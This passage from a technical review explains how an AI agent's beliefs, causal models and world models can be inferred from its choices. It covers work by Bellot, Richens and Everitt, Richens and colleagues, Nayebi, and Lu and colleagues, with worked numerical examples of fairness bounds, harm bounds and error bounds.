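The paper's introduction claims that nobody can infer from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions to be fair or harmful. Under the paper's counterfactual definition, a decision is fair to a person if the AI believes the decision would have had the same expected utility had the person belonged to another group. Suppose a decision has an average utility of 0.7 for the members of one group. The training data don't show how the same people would have fared as members of the other group, so the AI may believe that their average would have been anything from 0 to 1. The counterfactual average minus the actual one is therefore between −0.7 and 0.3. Other data would move these endpoints, but the range is always 1 wide and includes 0, so an observer can never show that the AI believes it is being unfair, or that it believes it is close to fair.

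This result assumes that nobody has experimented with group membership. Suppose the AI is also grounded in an experiment that assigns everyone to the other group. If each group originally contained half the people, the other group's average was 0.8, and the average in the experiment is 0.75, then the reassigned half must average 0.7, and the gap is exactly 0. An experimenter can change the gender stated on an application form, though not the applicant's gender, and the stated gender may be the relevant attribute if the AI sees only the form.

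The introduction's claim is too strong for harm, because the paper derives bounds on harm that are often informative. It counts a treatment as harming a patient if the patient would have done better with some default treatment. Among the original patients, without the second drug, treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and treatment 0 cures 40 per cent. So at least 20 per cent of them must recover with treatment 1 but not with treatment 0, and at most 60 per cent can. If treatment 1 is the default, a grounded AI therefore believes that giving everyone treatment 0 would harm between 20 and 60 per cent of patients.

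More experiments may not narrow this range, since each patient gets only one treatment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that even exact knowledge of every action's effects does not, in general, identify counterfactuals that compare two actions in the same case.

### Choices under many interventions

An observer learns much more if they can change the agent's environment and watch what it chooses. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows how to recover a causal model from these choices, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains the method with a choice between two treatments.

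A version with numbers shows how it works. Suppose treatment 1 cures a patient who has some hidden condition, and treatment 0 cures a patient who doesn't. The observer wants to know *p*, the AI's credence that a patient who takes the second drug has the condition. The observer tells the AI that the patient has taken the drug with probability α, and that otherwise an experimenter has removed the condition. Treatment 1 then works with probability α*p*, and treatment 0 with probability 1 − α*p*. As α rises, an AI that maximises cures switches to treatment 1 when α*p* reaches 1/2. If it switches at an α of 0.625, its credence is 0.8. (If *p* is below 1/2 it never switches, and the observer should use an experimenter who induces the condition instead.)

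The probability α serves the same purpose as the number of winning sectors on the lottery wheel, and finitely many choices again only narrow *p* to an interval. If the AI picks treatment 0 when α is 0.6 and treatment 1 when α is 0.7, then *p* is between 0.714 and 0.833. The method also tolerates some error, measured as regret, which is the amount by which a choice's expected utility falls short of the best available. If the AI's regret may be as high as 0.05, the same two choices put *p* between 0.679 and 0.875.

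Richens and Everitt apply this idea to every variable that influences the agent's utility. They use local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the others, such as setting it to a constant or swapping yes and no. They prove that if an agent has zero regret under all probabilistic mixtures of these interventions, including some that hide information from it, its choices identify the causal graph and all the probabilities exactly. If the regret is small but not zero, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it, and the observer may miss weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems in which the best choice depends on the environment and the agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine its utility. The second condition excludes tasks in which the agent must first change its surroundings to get what it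 wants.

Richens and Everitt's result is consistent with the wide bounds in their paper with Bellot and colleagues, because the two results assume different data. In the medical example, an observer with Richens and Everitt's data would already have seen which treatment the AI chooses for patients on the second drug, while the other observer has to predict that choice. The recovered model is still useful for prediction because it also determines the best choices under other utility functions and more complicated interventions.

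The theorem assumes unlimited data of a kind that is hard to obtain. Levine leaves open how many experiments an observer would need if each showed only one action sampled from the agent's policy. He suggests starting with two-variable problems, where one can calculate the identified set exactly.

### Goals with many steps

Changing the agent's goal is often easier than changing its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue sequences of sub-goals in an environment they can fully observe. The observer wants to recover the transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to another.

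Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with the same probability on each push. In a type of goal that Nayebi describes, the robot must bet in advance that the door will open at most *k* times in *n* pushes or that it will open more than *k* times. If the robot has a credence of 0.7 that any one push will open the door, then with 10 pushes it bets on more than 6 openings when *k* is 6, but on at most 7 when *k* is 7. An observer can infer from these two choices that the robot's credence is between about 0.645 and 0.741. With 100 pushes, the corresponding choices narrow the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704.

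Longer goals replace the lottery wheel here, because counting successes over many attempts creates a scale for measuring a single probability. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state need not reveal any bound on the transition probabilities. Its choices can show which action makes an outcome more likely, but not how likely the outcome is. Comparing two tickets with the same prize had the same limitation.

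The main theorem allows for failure. The agent must achieve every goal of up to *n* sub-goals with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. If *P* is the true transition probability, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / [(*n* − 1)(1 − δ)])

If *P* is 0.7, *n* is 101 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.068, and this bound halves if *n* rises to 401. With the same *P* and an *n* of 1,001, the error is at most 0.065 even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as it could. For rare transitions, the error can be very large relative to the transition's probability.

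This theorem recovers the truth about the environment, because it measures failure against what would really work. To recover the agent's credences, Richens and colleagues suggest assuming that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model. The same algorithm and error bound then apply to that model. This assumption requires less of the agent than Savage's postulates do, since the agent needn't rank every pair of options or plan perfectly.

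If an agent satisfies both conditions, its beliefs about transitions must be close to the truth, which gives an observer a reason to accept approximate grounding. But better knowledge of the transitions wouldn't narrow the medical bounds, because the observer already knows the transition probabilities there, which are the chances of each combination of blood pressure and recovery after each treatment. Richens and colleagues note that transition probabilities generally don't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

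The three results therefore differ mainly in what the observer gets to see:

| Work | Data | Assumed competence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellot and colleagues | Results of every decision in training | Correct beliefs about those results | Bounds on preferences after an intervention |
| Richens and Everitt | Choices under all mixtures of local interventions | Low regret under every one | Causal model, exact at zero regret |
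| Richens and colleagues | Choices for many multi-step goals in one environment | Limited failure rate on every goal | Transition probabilities, more accurate for longer goals |

All three take the agent's utility or goal as known, apart from the partial relaxation by Bellot and colleagues.

### Agents that are competent only in places

Few real agents have a limited failure rate on every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a deterministic agent responds only to the current state and the goal, and is not optimal, it will exceed any failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently long goal. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the proof by Richens and colleagues requires competence only on a small set of *n* test goals. In their experiments, with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely on some goals, but the average error fell roughly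 in proportion to 1/√*n*.

Nayebi replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret, and also allows the agent to choose at random, which suits language models better. A low average regret restricts the agent's choices most when a mistake would greatly reduce its chance of success. Suppose an agent achieves 95 per cent of the best possible success rate. If one option succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, the agent can take the wrong one in at most 7.5 per cent of runs. If the success rates are 52 and 48 per cent, it could take the wrong one in 65 per cent of runs. Nayebi's error bound therefore contains a term that is larger than the average regret and doesn't shrink as the goals get longer.

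The recovery results also depend on the agent seeing the full state of its environment. A language model reading a prompt usually sees only part of it. Nayebi points out that when an agent sees only part of the state, different hidden dynamics can lead to the same behaviour on every goal up to a given length. An observer then can't tell from its behaviour on those goals which dynamics the agent has learned.

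Lu and colleagues look for the individual transitions that an agent understands. They have the agent choose between aiming for exactly *r* successes in *n* attempts and aiming for exactly *r* + 1. The higher number is more likely only if the chance of success on one attempt is above (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1), so an optimal agent's choices across values of *r* place that chance in an interval 1/(*n* + 1) wide. For a transition probability of 0.7, an *n* of 100 and a failure rate of 0.01, their error bound is about 0.007, compared with 0.065 from the formula of Richens and colleagues.

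The procedure certifies a transition only after checking the interval that bounds the agent's belief against the true probability, or a good estimate of it. It can therefore show that an agent is right about something the observer already knows, which is useful before deployment. In a simulated maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when the task involved objects at uncertified transitions.

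Without that check, the observer cannot tell whether an agent that performs badly has accurate beliefs but plans badly, or plans well from false beliefs, and more choices on the same goals may not settle the question. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour counts as competent. The two explanations can imply different choices once the environment changes.
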